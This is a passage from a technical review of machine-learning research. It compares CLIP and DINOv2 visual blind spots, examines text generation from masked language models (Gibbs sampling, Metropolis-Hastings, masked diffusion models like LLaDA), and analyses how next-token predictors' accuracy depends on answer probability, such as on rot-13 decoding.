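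*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) supports this. It kept LLaVA-1.5's encoder unchanged and modified the decoding, comparing output probabilities with and without the image to give the image more influence. This raised the MMVP score by about six points, roughly as much as adding DINOv2's vectors did.

The search criterion is also consistent with this explanation. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and a trained readout may detect the difference, as it did with colour binding. The search also compared only one vector per image, whereas LLaVA receives the patch vectors too. Tong and colleagues tested GPT-4V with the answer options swapped and relabelled, and its score stayed between 37% and 41%. They took this as further evidence that the errors came from the model's vision, but it rules out only sensitivity to the order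 or labels of the options.

Making CLIP more like DINOv2 has had little effect on its MMVP-VLM accuracy. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) adjusted three CLIP models so that the similarities they compute between images came closer to DINOv2's. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 3.0 points, or three to four pairs out of 135.

### Searching in the other direction

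The search can find only CLIP's mistakes, because it uses DINOv2's similarity scores as the standard. DINOv2 also has limitations, and its scene vectors, like CLIP's, are close to sums of object vectors. A fair comparison would also require a search for images that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, searched for images that CLIP confuses and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, separates, and for the reverse. In the original comparison, CLIP and DINOv2 had learned from different images, so they trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same architecture and the same number of passes through the data. Only CLIP received the captions. A linear classifier on the frozen vectors reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO.

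They looked for pairs with a similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other, and found examples in both directions. The pairs with high similarity only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same printed text, even when the style or setting differed. The pairs with high similarity only in DINO shared colours and visual style. DINO was also less sensitive to changes in orientation, the first item on Tong and colleagues' list of CLIP's weaknesses.

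The two searches show that each model confuses some pairs of images that the other separates, but they don't show which model confuses more. Liu and colleagues don't report how many pairs each search found, and they didn't turn the pairs that only the self-supervised model confuses into a benchmark with questions for models and people.

The paper's numerical check is suggestive but small. For pictures of different letters and digits, the average similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP kept the characters further apart. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. The paper presents the second result as evidence that DINO is more sensitive to visual structure, but a gap of 0.019 means little when the two models may spread their vectors differently. Comparing the two sets of images within each model is safer. In DINO, the characters were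 far more similar to each other than the patterns were, and the difference was about half as large in CLIP.

CLIP was also more accurate than DINO at recognising car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%). Captions often name a car's make or a bird's species, so they can train an encoder to detect small visual differences. CLIP probably confuses some images because it learns the details that help to identify a caption, and few captions mention which way a dog is facing. Its results on cars and birds show that the confusions can't come from a general insensitivity to detail.

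Studies of the released models find similar contrasts, although those models also differ in training data. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a feature in CLIP that responds to accidents in both photographs and cartoons, while DINOv2 divided the same images among several low-level visual patterns. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found features for depth, perspective and geometry only in DINOv2, and features that combine an object with its printed name only in SigLIP. Sensitivity to text can also be a disadvantage. When *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) added text labels to ImageNet photographs, CLIP grouped the photographs by those labels, while DINOv2 grouped them by content.

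### Web-scale training without the captions

Ten million images is a small training set by current standards, and Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, made the same kind of comparison with two billion. The images came from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's training data. They trained CLIP models on the images and captions, and models they call Web-DINO on the images alone, using DINOv2's objective. All the models had between one and seven billion parameters. They then froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model, trained the combination in the same way, and averaged the results on 16 sets of questions about images.

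Among smaller models, CLIP did better overall, but it stopped improving at about three billion parameters while Web-DINO continued to improve. From five billion parameters on, Web-DINO's average could exceed CLIP's. The blind spots are clearer in the results by question type. Web-DINO led on questions that depend mainly on visual detail, and its lead grew with model size. CLIP was better at questions about text and charts, but this gap narrowed with size, and the largest Web-DINO model closed it after training on eight billion examples.

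The weakness with text therefore came largely from data and scale. Web-DINO was trained without captions but still learned features that help answer questions about text, presumably because many web images contain writing. Fan and colleagues found that training on a larger share of such images especially improved performance on these questions. DINOv2's objective doesn't prevent an encoder from learning about text. The converse blind spot in Liu and colleagues' small models might also shrink in larger ones.

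The advantage in visual detail is better evidence that the objective matters, because it persisted on identical images and didn't shrink as the models grew. A third set of models also suggests that the objective matters. Fan and colleagues trained masked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, on the same two billion images. These models did better than Web-DINO on text and charts at every size but worse on the other types of question.

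Still, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. CLIP's objective requires captions, and the captions determine which details are worth encoding. Stone and colleagues' model improved greatly when trained on richer captions with the same contrastive loss, so CLIP's deficit in visual detail may come from terse web captions as much as from the loss. Adding a CLIP model trained on detailed captions to Fan and colleagues' comparison would test this. Repeating Tong and colleagues' search with these large models would also help, since averages over broad types of question don't show whether the models still have difficulty telling the same pairs of images apart.

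### Similarity from one dataset to another

CLIP and DINOv2 can represent one set of images similarly and another differently. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) studied how much this happens among 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft, textures and medical images.

Each dataset has a list of 2,016 linear CKA scores, one for every pair of models. For two datasets, $A$ and $B$, $\rho(s_A,s_B)$ is the correlation between their lists. It is high if the pairs of models that are relatively similar on $A$ are also relatively similar on $B$, even if all the scores are lower on $B$. The average correlation over all pairs of datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the ranking of model pairs by similarity on one dataset is a useful but imperfect guide to their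 ranking on another.

Ciernik and colleagues then repeated the calculation for groups of models. The objective affected consistency, or how well similarities carried over from one dataset to another, more than the architecture or the number of parameters did. In this sense the objective "drives" consistency. Similarities among self-supervised models such as DINOv2 carried over best, and those between image-text models such as CLIP and models trained to classify images carried over worst. Consistency is distinct from the level of similarity. Image-text models had the most similar representations of all, but their relative similarities were less consistent than those of self-supervised models.

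They suggest that training on captions or class labels ties a representation to particular categories, which may not suit a dataset with different ones. But they acknowledge that the objective and the training data are strongly linked in their sample. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a classifier. They also took the vectors from different places in different kinds of model, so the self-supervised vectors may have been further removed from the training task. The results show that groups of existing models differ, but controlled training like Liu and colleagues' would be needed to show that the objective causes the difference.

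Ciernik and colleagues also compared the similarity of models' representations with the models' accuracy. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy, and no two accurate models had very different representations. On ImageNet, which covers many subjects, many pairs of accurate models had very different representations. Good performance on varied photographs evidently doesn't require one particular representation, which is a problem for the general form of the convergence claim. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that whether the platonic representation hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

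## Text generation from masked language models

BERT does well on tests of language understanding, but its training doesn't give it a way to generate text. An autoregressive model can generate text by sampling one token at a time from the probabilities it learned in training. BERT learned to fill a few gaps in mostly visible text, whereas writing from scratch starts with every position blank. Filling all the blanks at once doesn't work, because BERT predicts each token independently and the predictions can contradict each other, as with the colours of the cube and the sphere.

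*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats next-token prediction as a special case of masking in which all the tokens to the right are hidden. On that view, the two objectives differ only in which tokens they hide and how often, so BERT's difficulty generating text might come from its low masking rate or the way people try to get text out of it, rather than masking itself.

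### Gibbs sampling from BERT

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, proposed writing by repeated replacement:

1. Start with a row of 40 blanks.
2. Pick a position at random and blank it out.
3. Let BERT compute the probability of each word at that position, given all the other positions, and draw one of the 100 most probable words.
4. Put the word in and go back to step 2, many times over.

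This is Gibbs sampling, a standard method in statistics. If the probabilities in step 3 all come from a single joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every whole text, then in the long run each text appears in proportion to its probability.

Wang and Cho generated 1,000 texts each from two sizes of BERT and OpenAI's first GPT, which is about as large as the smaller BERT. They measured perplexity, which is high when a separate language model, trained on Wikipedia, assigns a text low probability. They also measured self-BLEU, which is high when a model's texts resemble one another, and asked people to rate fluency on a four-point scale.

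| Source of the text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 331 | 9.4 | 2.37 |
| BERT base | 279 | 10.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT | 154 | 40.0 | 2.80 |
| Real sentences from Wikipedia | 54 | 9.8 | not rated |
| Real sentences from books | 314 | 12.5 | not rated |

The perplexities are of little use because real sentences from books score about as badly as BERT's. GPT may score better partly because its sentences are generic, as its high self-BLEU suggests.

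The fluency ratings are more informative. With 100 rated sentences per model, the standard error of each average is only 0.05 to 0.08, so BERT large is clearly less fluent than GPT, while the gap between BERT base and GPT is borderline. Wang and Cho point out that all three averages lie within one standard deviation of each other, but the standard deviation measures how much single sentences vary, not the uncertainty of the averages. Fluency is a lenient test. One of BERT's samples reads smoothly but describes a place with connections to "potenza and maradona", a city and apparently a footballer.

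### Predictions that fit no joint distribution

Gibbs sampling has its guarantee only if the model's predictions come from one joint distribution, and a masked model's predictions need not. Take a text with two positions, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which holds one of two words, coded 0 and 1. Suppose a masked model gives these probabilities:

| | If the other word is 1 | If the other word is 0 |
|---|---|---|
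| Probability that $x_1=1$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability that $x_2=1$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the two words depend on each other. It is the factor by which the odds of a 1 in one position grow when the other position changes from 0 to 1. The two rows give

$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.5/0.5}=9\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.4/0.6}=2.25$$

Now suppose a joint distribution did exist, and write $p_{ab}$ for the probability that $x_1=a$ and $x_2=b$. The odds ratio for $x_1$ would be $(p_{11}/p_{01})/(p_{10}/p_{00})$ and the one for $x_2$ would be $(p_{11}/p_{10})/(p_{01}/p_{00})$. Both equal

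$$\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}$$

A joint distribution has only one odds ratio, so none can fit both rows.

A Gibbs sampler still runs on these numbers and converges, but the result depends on which word was updated last. If the sampler updates $x_1$ and $x_2$ in turn, both words are 1 in 49% of the texts just after an update of $x_1$, and in 43% just after an update of $x_2$.

In *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) give a starker example: the first word matches the second 99% of the time, but the second has a 50% chance of being either of two words, whatever the first is. They also found the mistake in Wang and Cho's argument that BERT's predictions belong to a joint distribution. That distribution adds up a score for every token, and each token's score depends on all the other tokens.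 Replacing one word therefore changes the scores of the rest, but BERT's prediction for that word leaves those changes out. Wang and Cho later published an erratum.

A simple count explains why there is room for conflict. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, compare how many numbers a joint distribution has with how many a masked model supplies. For texts of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ words, the joint distribution is fixed by

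$$V^L-1$$

free numbers. A masked model that predicts one token from all the others supplies

$$L\,(V^L-V^{L-1})$$

With two positions and two possible words, three numbers specify a joint distribution, but the table above has four. An autoregressive model supplies exactly three, one for the first word and two for the second. Its probabilities therefore can't contradict each other in this way, even before training, though they may be wrong.

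A model that fully minimised the masked loss would make consistent predictions, because the training texts come from a joint distribution. Likewise, a model that fully minimised the contrastive loss would not confuse the colours of the cube and the sphere. Both kinds of error arise in models that fall short of the minimum, and the masked loss has no term that directly penalises inconsistent predictions.

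Young and colleagues measured how inconsistent real models are. They tested RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, on 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as brown cats, brown dogs, white cats and white dogs, each in a surrounding sentence. As in the example above, the two odds ratios should be equal. They calculated one of the eight probabilities from the other seven and compared the result with the model's own figure. The logarithms differed by 0.84 on average for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.79 for the larger. Because the equation is a product, the logarithms of the two odds ratios differ by the same amount, so the ratios typically differ by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 4 in the example. They call their way of choosing the word pairs "somewhat unprincipled", so other pairs might give somewhat different figures.

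The inconsistencies can also change a model's answers. UL2, a masked model with 20 billion parameters, can fill a blank with a whole span of text. Young and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions in versions that differed only in which words were masked. In some versions, they hid the last few words of the question and supplied them as the start of the model's output, so no information was lost. On subjects where the model was right more than 40% of the time, it chose different answers for two such versions 14% of the time on average. Taking the answer with the highest probability in any of up to ten versions often improved accuracy, so the conflicting predictions were not just noise.

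### The Metropolis-Hastings correction

Goyal and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a joint distribution first. They give a whole text the score

$$S(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{\setminus t})$$

where $x_{\setminus t}$ is the text with token $t$ blanked out, and define the probability of the text as proportional to $e^{S(x)}$. In a second version, they add up the model's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities.

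To draw texts from this distribution, they use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. BERT proposes a new word for one position, as in Gibbs sampling, which turns the text $x$ into $x'$. The sampler accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{e^{S(x')}\,q(x\mid x')}{e^{S(x)}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

and otherwise keeps the old word. Here $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability BERT gave to the new word and $q(x\mid x')$ the probability it gave to the old one. The division by $q(x'\mid x)$ stops the sampler from favouring a word merely because BERT proposes it often. In the long run, the sampler produces texts in the chosen proportions even if BERT's predictions contradict each other. Young and colleagues list this work among studies that assume the predictions are consistent, but the acceptance step exists because Goyal and colleagues did not assume it. The price is computing time, since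 scoring a text of 40 tokens takes 40 runs of the model.

The correction made the texts more coherent. Three people rated the coherence of texts from BERT base at 1.23 out of 4 with Gibbs sampling and 2.05 with the correction and raw scores. For BERT large, the ratings were 1.15 and 2.00. Goyal and colleagues let the Gibbs sampler draw from the whole vocabulary, whereas Wang and Cho had restricted it to 100 words. This difference probably explains part of the Gibbs sampler's low ratings here.

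They also sampled translations from German into English, using masked models trained to translate. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, the corrected sampler scored 24.7 and the Gibbs sampler 9.0. The Gibbs sampler's translations got worse the longer it ran. Restricting it to the most probable words, up to a combined probability of 80%, raised its score to 23.6, but the share of steps that changed a word fell from 36% to 6%. The model's top choices were evidently good, but its probabilities poorly reflected how often less likely words should appear. When the corrected sampler gradually concentrated on high-scoring texts, it reached 30.1 on the full test, compared with 30.2 for an autoregressive model. However, translation allows much less freedom than open-ended writing, because the German sentence settles most of the content.

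Goyal and colleagues' experiments show that BERT's predictions can be combined into a useful score for whole texts. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that masked training implicitly teaches a model a distribution over whole texts, because any score that can be calculated for every text defines a distribution.

That score also has a flaw. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) illustrates it with DeBERTa, an improved relative of BERT, which gives "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" a score of −2.1 and the far more common word "super" a lower score of −9.6. The long word consists of nine tokens, and each is almost certain given the other eight. Adding up such predictions favors text whose tokens are easy to predict from one another, even if the text as a whole is rare.

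### Writing from left to right with DeBERTa

Samuel's own method of generating text with a masked model is much simpler. He puts a blank after the prompt, has DeBERTa fill it, adds another blank after the new word and repeats. DeBERTa's training texts always ended with a special marker, and it often filled a single blank before the marker with a full stop. He therefore adds two more blanks before the marker and uses only the prediction for the first of the three.

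The inconsistency can't affect this procedure. It uses one prediction for each new token given the text so far, and by the chain rule these predictions always define a joint distribution. It doesn't use the conflicting predictions that DeBERTa would make for other patterns of blanks.

With one example translation in the prompt, DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters scored 23.7 BLEU from German into English when it generated text left to right. Gibbs sampling from the same model scored 2.6 when it began with blanks and 1.6 when it began with random words. The Gibbs sampler often repeated a token endlessly or produced fragments that did not fit together. The comparison slightly favours the left-to-right method, which searched for the most probable translation while the Gibbs sampler drew words at random. But both methods used the same weights, so a large part of the failure comes from how the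 Gibbs sampler generates text.

The success depends on the prompt. With a long prompt and three blanks at the end, nearly all the text is visible, much as in DeBERTa's training. Good translations therefore don't show that the model could generate text without a prompt.

Samuel also compared DeBERTa with a version of GPT-3 of about the same size, again with one example in each prompt.

| Test | DeBERTa, 1.5 billion parameters | GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters |
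|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE, average) | 68.4 | 57.8 |
| Completing texts and resolving pronouns (average) | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| Translation, six directions (BLEU, average) | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 14.3 | 26.5 |

Samuel suggests that masking causes the weakness on quiz questions. When most of a text is visible, a model can often find a missing fact in the surrounding sentences and has less need to store it. But the models' training data also differed. DeBERTa trained on 78 gigabytes of mostly English text, while the filtered web crawl in GPT-3's training set alone came to 570 gigabytes. The smaller and less varied data could account for the weak translations and some of the missing facts. DeBERTa also used more than three times as much computation in training, so its better language understanding can't be credited to masking alone.

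Left-to-right scoring understates what DeBERTa can do. On ReCoRD, where a model has to choose the right name for a gap in a news summary, DeBERTa was correct 77.2% of the time with left-to-right probabilities and 87.1% of the time with a score that also used the text to the right of each token.

### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models remove the empty-page problem by changing how much text training hides. The best-known example is LLaDA, a model with eight billion parameters from *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient language models, contrasts BERT's fixed masking rate with LLaDA's random one. For every training text, LLaDA's procedure draws a rate $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides about that share of the tokens. The loss is

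$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right]$$

where $M$ again stands for the masked positions, $\tilde{x}$ for the text with its blanks, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over texts, rates and choices of blanks. As *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains, the factor $1/t$ makes up for the fact that a higher rate puts more terms into the sum.

A short calculation shows why this loss can train a writer. If each of the $n$ tokens is hidden independently with probability $t$, the total weight on versions with exactly $k$ blanks is

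$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{t}\binom{n}{k}t^k(1-t)^{n-k}\,dt=\frac{1}{k}$$

Such a version has $k$ predictions, so dividing its total loss by $k$ gives the average loss per prediction. The whole loss is therefore a sum of $n$ terms, one for each number of blanks from $n$ down to 1. An autoregressive loss has the same form, because a left-to-right model predicts one token with $n$ missing, the next with $n-1$ missing, and so on. LLaDA's loss is the same chain-rule loss averaged over every order of filling in the tokens.

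Masking 15% of tokens trains BERT on only a narrow range of these terms. A 40-token text usually has about six blanks during training, and almost never the 30 or 40 it has when generation begins.

The average over orders also explains why LLaDA optimises a bound on the log-likelihood rather than the log-likelihood itself, as *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) notes. Different orders may give the same text different probabilities, and the average of their logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of their average. The loss only requires each order to work reasonably well and doesn't force the orders to agree, so a masked diffusion model can still be inconsistent.

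A well-trained masked diffusion model avoids such colour clashes if it fills in one token at a time, but if it fills both gaps in the same step, it is as prone to them as BERT. Filling in several tokens per step makes these models fast but tends to make their text less coherent.

In practice, the large models generate text in blocks from left to right and use a flexible order only within each block. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists blocks of 32 tokens for LLaDA and several of its successors, 16 for one model from the Nemotron family, and four for FLARE, a model from 2026. LLaDA was trained on whole texts and uses blocks only during generation.

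After training on 2.3 trillion tokens, LLaDA outperformed LLaMA2 7B, an autoregressive model from Meta, on nearly all tasks, and its paper calls it competitive with the newer LLaMA3 8B. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends LLaDA to images, describes LLaDA's language performance as slightly below LLaMA3's. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA also trailed Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, autoregressive models from Alibaba. The paper's own eight-billion-parameter model, iLLaDA, was trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens and is competitive with Qwen2.5 7B on several benchmarks. The paper also says masked diffusion models have advantages when scarce data must be repeated in training, and when a question reverses the order in which a fact was stated.

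In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled masked models up to 100 billion parameters and report results on a par with comparable autoregressive models. But they converted existing autoregressive models instead of training from scratch, so some of the ability may come from next-token training. iLLaDA is better evidence about masking because it was trained only on a masking objective from the start. It shows that a masked model can write about as well as a good autoregressive model of its size from 2024, but not that masking is as efficient. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes virtually all language models in commercial use as autoregressive.

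### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

Comparisons between released models don't control for training data, so two groups trained masked and next-token models on identical text. They call the masked models encoders and the next-token models decoders. The two models in each pair still differ in attention as well as objective, as BERT and GPT did.

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ettin models, pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to one billion parameters, trained on up to two trillion tokens. The encoders were better than the decoders at classification and at finding relevant documents. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, compared with 88.2 for a decoder with 400 million.

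The decoders were better on average at tasks meant for generative models. Weller and colleagues tested the encoders on these tasks using Samuel's method with three blanks. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scored slightly higher on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with 35.6 against 33.6. The decoders were far ahead on TriviaQA, which supports Samuel's suggestion that masked training stores fewer facts. Unlike in Samuel's comparison, both kinds of model had the same training data. The decoders were also far ahead on HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the right ending for a text. DeBERTa's earlier lead over GPT-3 on that test therefore probably came from its longer training or from Samuel's scoring method, which used the text on both sides of the blanks.

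Weller and colleagues then trained each model for another 50 billion tokens under the other objective, but this did not close the gaps. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder scored 41.4 on document retrieval and the original encoder scored 42.2. Conversion hardly changed the decoders' scores on MNLI. On the generative tasks, encoders converted to next-token prediction did about as well as the original decoders at 68 million parameters, but scored more than six points lower at one billion. At that size, the converted encoder scored 18.9 on GSM8k, a test of school mathematics, and the original decoder scored 32.0. The converted encoder did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 37.0 to the decoder's 27.0.

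The widening gap may have a cause other than the objective. Weller and colleagues cut the continued training of the largest models to about a third because they lacked computing time. The GSM8k figures come from those models, so they may understate how much conversion can recover.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) were more favourable to conversion in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They trained 38 models with 210 million to one billion parameters, most of them on 100 billion tokens, and tested them on four kinds of task that don't involve writing. Masked training gave better results on classifying texts and answering questions about a passage. Next-token training did as well or better on labelling single words.

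When both kinds of model were trained for another 22,000 steps with masking, those that had started with next-token prediction were clearly better at classification than those that had used masking throughout. They also kept their lead in labelling words and caught up in question answering and retrieval. Among models trained from scratch with the same total amount of training, those that used next-token prediction for the first quarter and masking for the rest did better than those that used masking alone.

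The two studies used almost the same amount of continued training, about 50 billion tokens, but this was half as much as the original training for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues and only 2.5% as much for Weller and colleagues. Weller and colleagues offer another reason: a next-token model learns from every token in a text and a masked model only from the hidden ones, so next-token training has an early advantage that shrinks as the data grow. The other study's learning curves fit this account, with next-token training ahead on classification and question answering for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps before masked training overtook it.

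Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test text generation, so only the Ettin models show how much masking hurts it when the training data are the same. The Ettin encoders were trained with 30% of tokens masked for most of training and 15% at the end. Training an encoder on the same text but at all masking rates, the range used for LLaDA, would show how much of the decoders' lead comes from the low masking rate and how much from masking itself.

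## Sensitivity to probability in next-token predictors

An autoregressive model learns how likely each word is to follow the text before it. This helps it write fluently, but many tasks have only one right answer, which may be very unlikely text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made far more mistakes when the right answer was unlikely text, even in tasks where a simple procedure determines the answer and probability should make no difference. They trace these mistakes to training on next-word prediction. The mistakes are well documented, but they may not be specific to that objective, because any model that learns how common different texts are should be prone to them, whatever order it predicts the words in.

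### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy and colleagues try to predict a system's behaviour from the problem it developed to solve, as biologists sometimes do with animals. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds each year, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that depend less on stored seeds. Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that they would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and better when the right answer is likely text. They also expected the probability of the input to matter, but less. They claim only that rare tasks and unlikely text are harder for models, not that models can't handle them.

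They tested the predictions on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple fixed procedure. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The 13-place version, rot-13, is popular on web forums for hiding spoilers. Other tasks included reversing the order of words, counting, sorting and translating from Pig Latin, a children's code that moves a word's first consonants to its end and adds "ay".

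To vary the probability of the right answer, researchers took 100 sentences from a news site and replaced some of the words with less likely ones of the same length. They then shuffled each altered sentence, leaving the first and last words in place. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The same procedure decodes all three versions.

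| Task (GPT-4, % correct) | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing the order of words | 97 | 53 |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83 | 28 |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Forming an acronym from first letters | 76 | 67 |

In the article task, an unlikely answer also means an unlikely input, so the main experiment can't separate their effects, although further tests suggested that the answer's probability was the cause. The acronym task compared common and rare words instead of likely and unlikely sentences. The effect was small for GPT-4 but larger for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell from 39% with common words to 18% with rare ones.

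Counting tasks show sensitivity to probability without using unusual sentences. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The original experiment used only 30 lists of each length, but the pattern holds across lengths from 1 to 100. GPT-4's accuracy followed how common a number is in web text (a rank correlation of 0.88) more closely than how large it is (0.76).

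The frequency of the task mattered at least as much. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences whose letters had been shifted by one place, 76% with a shift of three and about half with a shift of 13, the three most common shifts on the web. It scored below 3% with every other shift, including 2% for a shift of two. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words only 3% of the time. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Lists of numbers served as a control because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted 82% of these lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

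A model has had more practice at common tasks, which explains these differences. The effect of the answer's probability is more distinctive, because it appears even when the task stays the same.

The probability of the input had a weaker effect, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences into rot-13 and 11% of shuffled ones, but input probability had no significant effect on reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. The exception was giving a public figure's date of birth, a task with no procedure to follow. GPT-4 was right for 99% of the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the least mentioned.

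Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison between improbable input and improbable output. Shifting a letter by 13 places twice gives the original letter, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly but encoded only 21% correctly, so it did worse when the gibberish was the output rather than the input.

### Bayes' rule and the strength of the evidence

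McCoy and colleagues derive the effect from Bayes' rule. With $x$ for the input and $y$ for a possible answer,

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the prior, or how likely the answer is as text before one considers the input, and $P(x\mid y)$ measures how well the input fits that answer. To compare two answers, one divides one equation by the other, and $P(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(y_1\mid x)}{P(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid y_1)}{P(x\mid y_2)}\times\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_2)}$$

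One test sentence in rot-13 was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose the coded text favours "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 50 times more likely before the model reads it. The odds for "owl" are then 20/50 = 0.4, a probability of about 29%, so a model that gives its most probable answer wrongly chooses "own". If the coded text favours "owl" by 200 to 1, the odds are 200/50 = 4, a probability of 80%, and the model correctly chooses "owl".

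A simple model of decoding shows how the strength of the evidence depends on skill. Suppose a model reads each coded letter correctly with probability $a$, and otherwise takes it for one of the other 25 letters, each equally likely. "Owl" and "own" differ in one letter. When the model reads that letter as an l, the evidence for "owl" over "own" is

$$\frac{a}{(1-a)/25}=\frac{25a}{1-a}$$

This is exactly 20 if the model decodes four letters in nine correctly, and 200 if it decodes eight in nine. As $a$ approaches 1, the evidence grows without limit while the prior stays the same, so the prior matters less and less. A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would give "own" zero probability.

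The next-token loss is therefore lowest at the right answer, provided that the training text contains correct decodings. As with the contrastive and masked losses, the errors occur because models don't reach that minimum. McCoy and colleagues add that a model needn't calculate the prior and the evidence separately to behave as if it did.

The same calculation implies that wrong answers should usually be close to the right one. The evidence against an answer with two wrong letters is the square of the evidence against an answer with one, or 40,000 to 1 for the more skilful model. GPT-4's rot-13 answers differed from the right sentences by an average of only 3.4 single-letter changes. When McCoy and colleagues put one unexpected word into each of the ordinary sentences, both models gave the expected word more often than the right one. For example, GPT-4 wrote "moment" instead of "monument"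 in "I will not give up even for a monument".

If a model reads letters no better than chance, the evidence ratio is 1 to 1 and the answer depends only on the prior. GPT-4 came close to this with a shift of ten places. Its answers were off by an average of 68 changes and often turned into famous sayings. For a sentence about a doctor of humanities, it gave "To be or not to be, that is the question", followed by more of the speech.

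The accuracy gap between likely and unlikely answers should shrink as a model approaches mastery of a task, but it can widen first. A model that can hardly do the task fails on both kinds of answer. As it improves, it succeeds first on likely answers, where the prior helps, and only later on unlikely ones.

### Chains of thought

A model's written reasoning can show where the bias enters. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode single words in a shift cipher one letter at a time and then write the whole word. The words all had seven letters and two tokens, and ranged in probability from words like "mariner" and "shrines" to strings like "xcbrouw". The three models showed similar trends, and the paper gives detailed counts for GPT-4 with two of the shifts.

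| GPT-4, out of 100 words | Shift of 4, likely word | Shift of 4, unlikely word | Rot-13, likely word | Rot-13, unlikely word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All letters right in the steps | 26 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Final answer right | 53 | 8 | 70 | 26 |
| Steps right, final answer wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Steps wrong, final answer right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |

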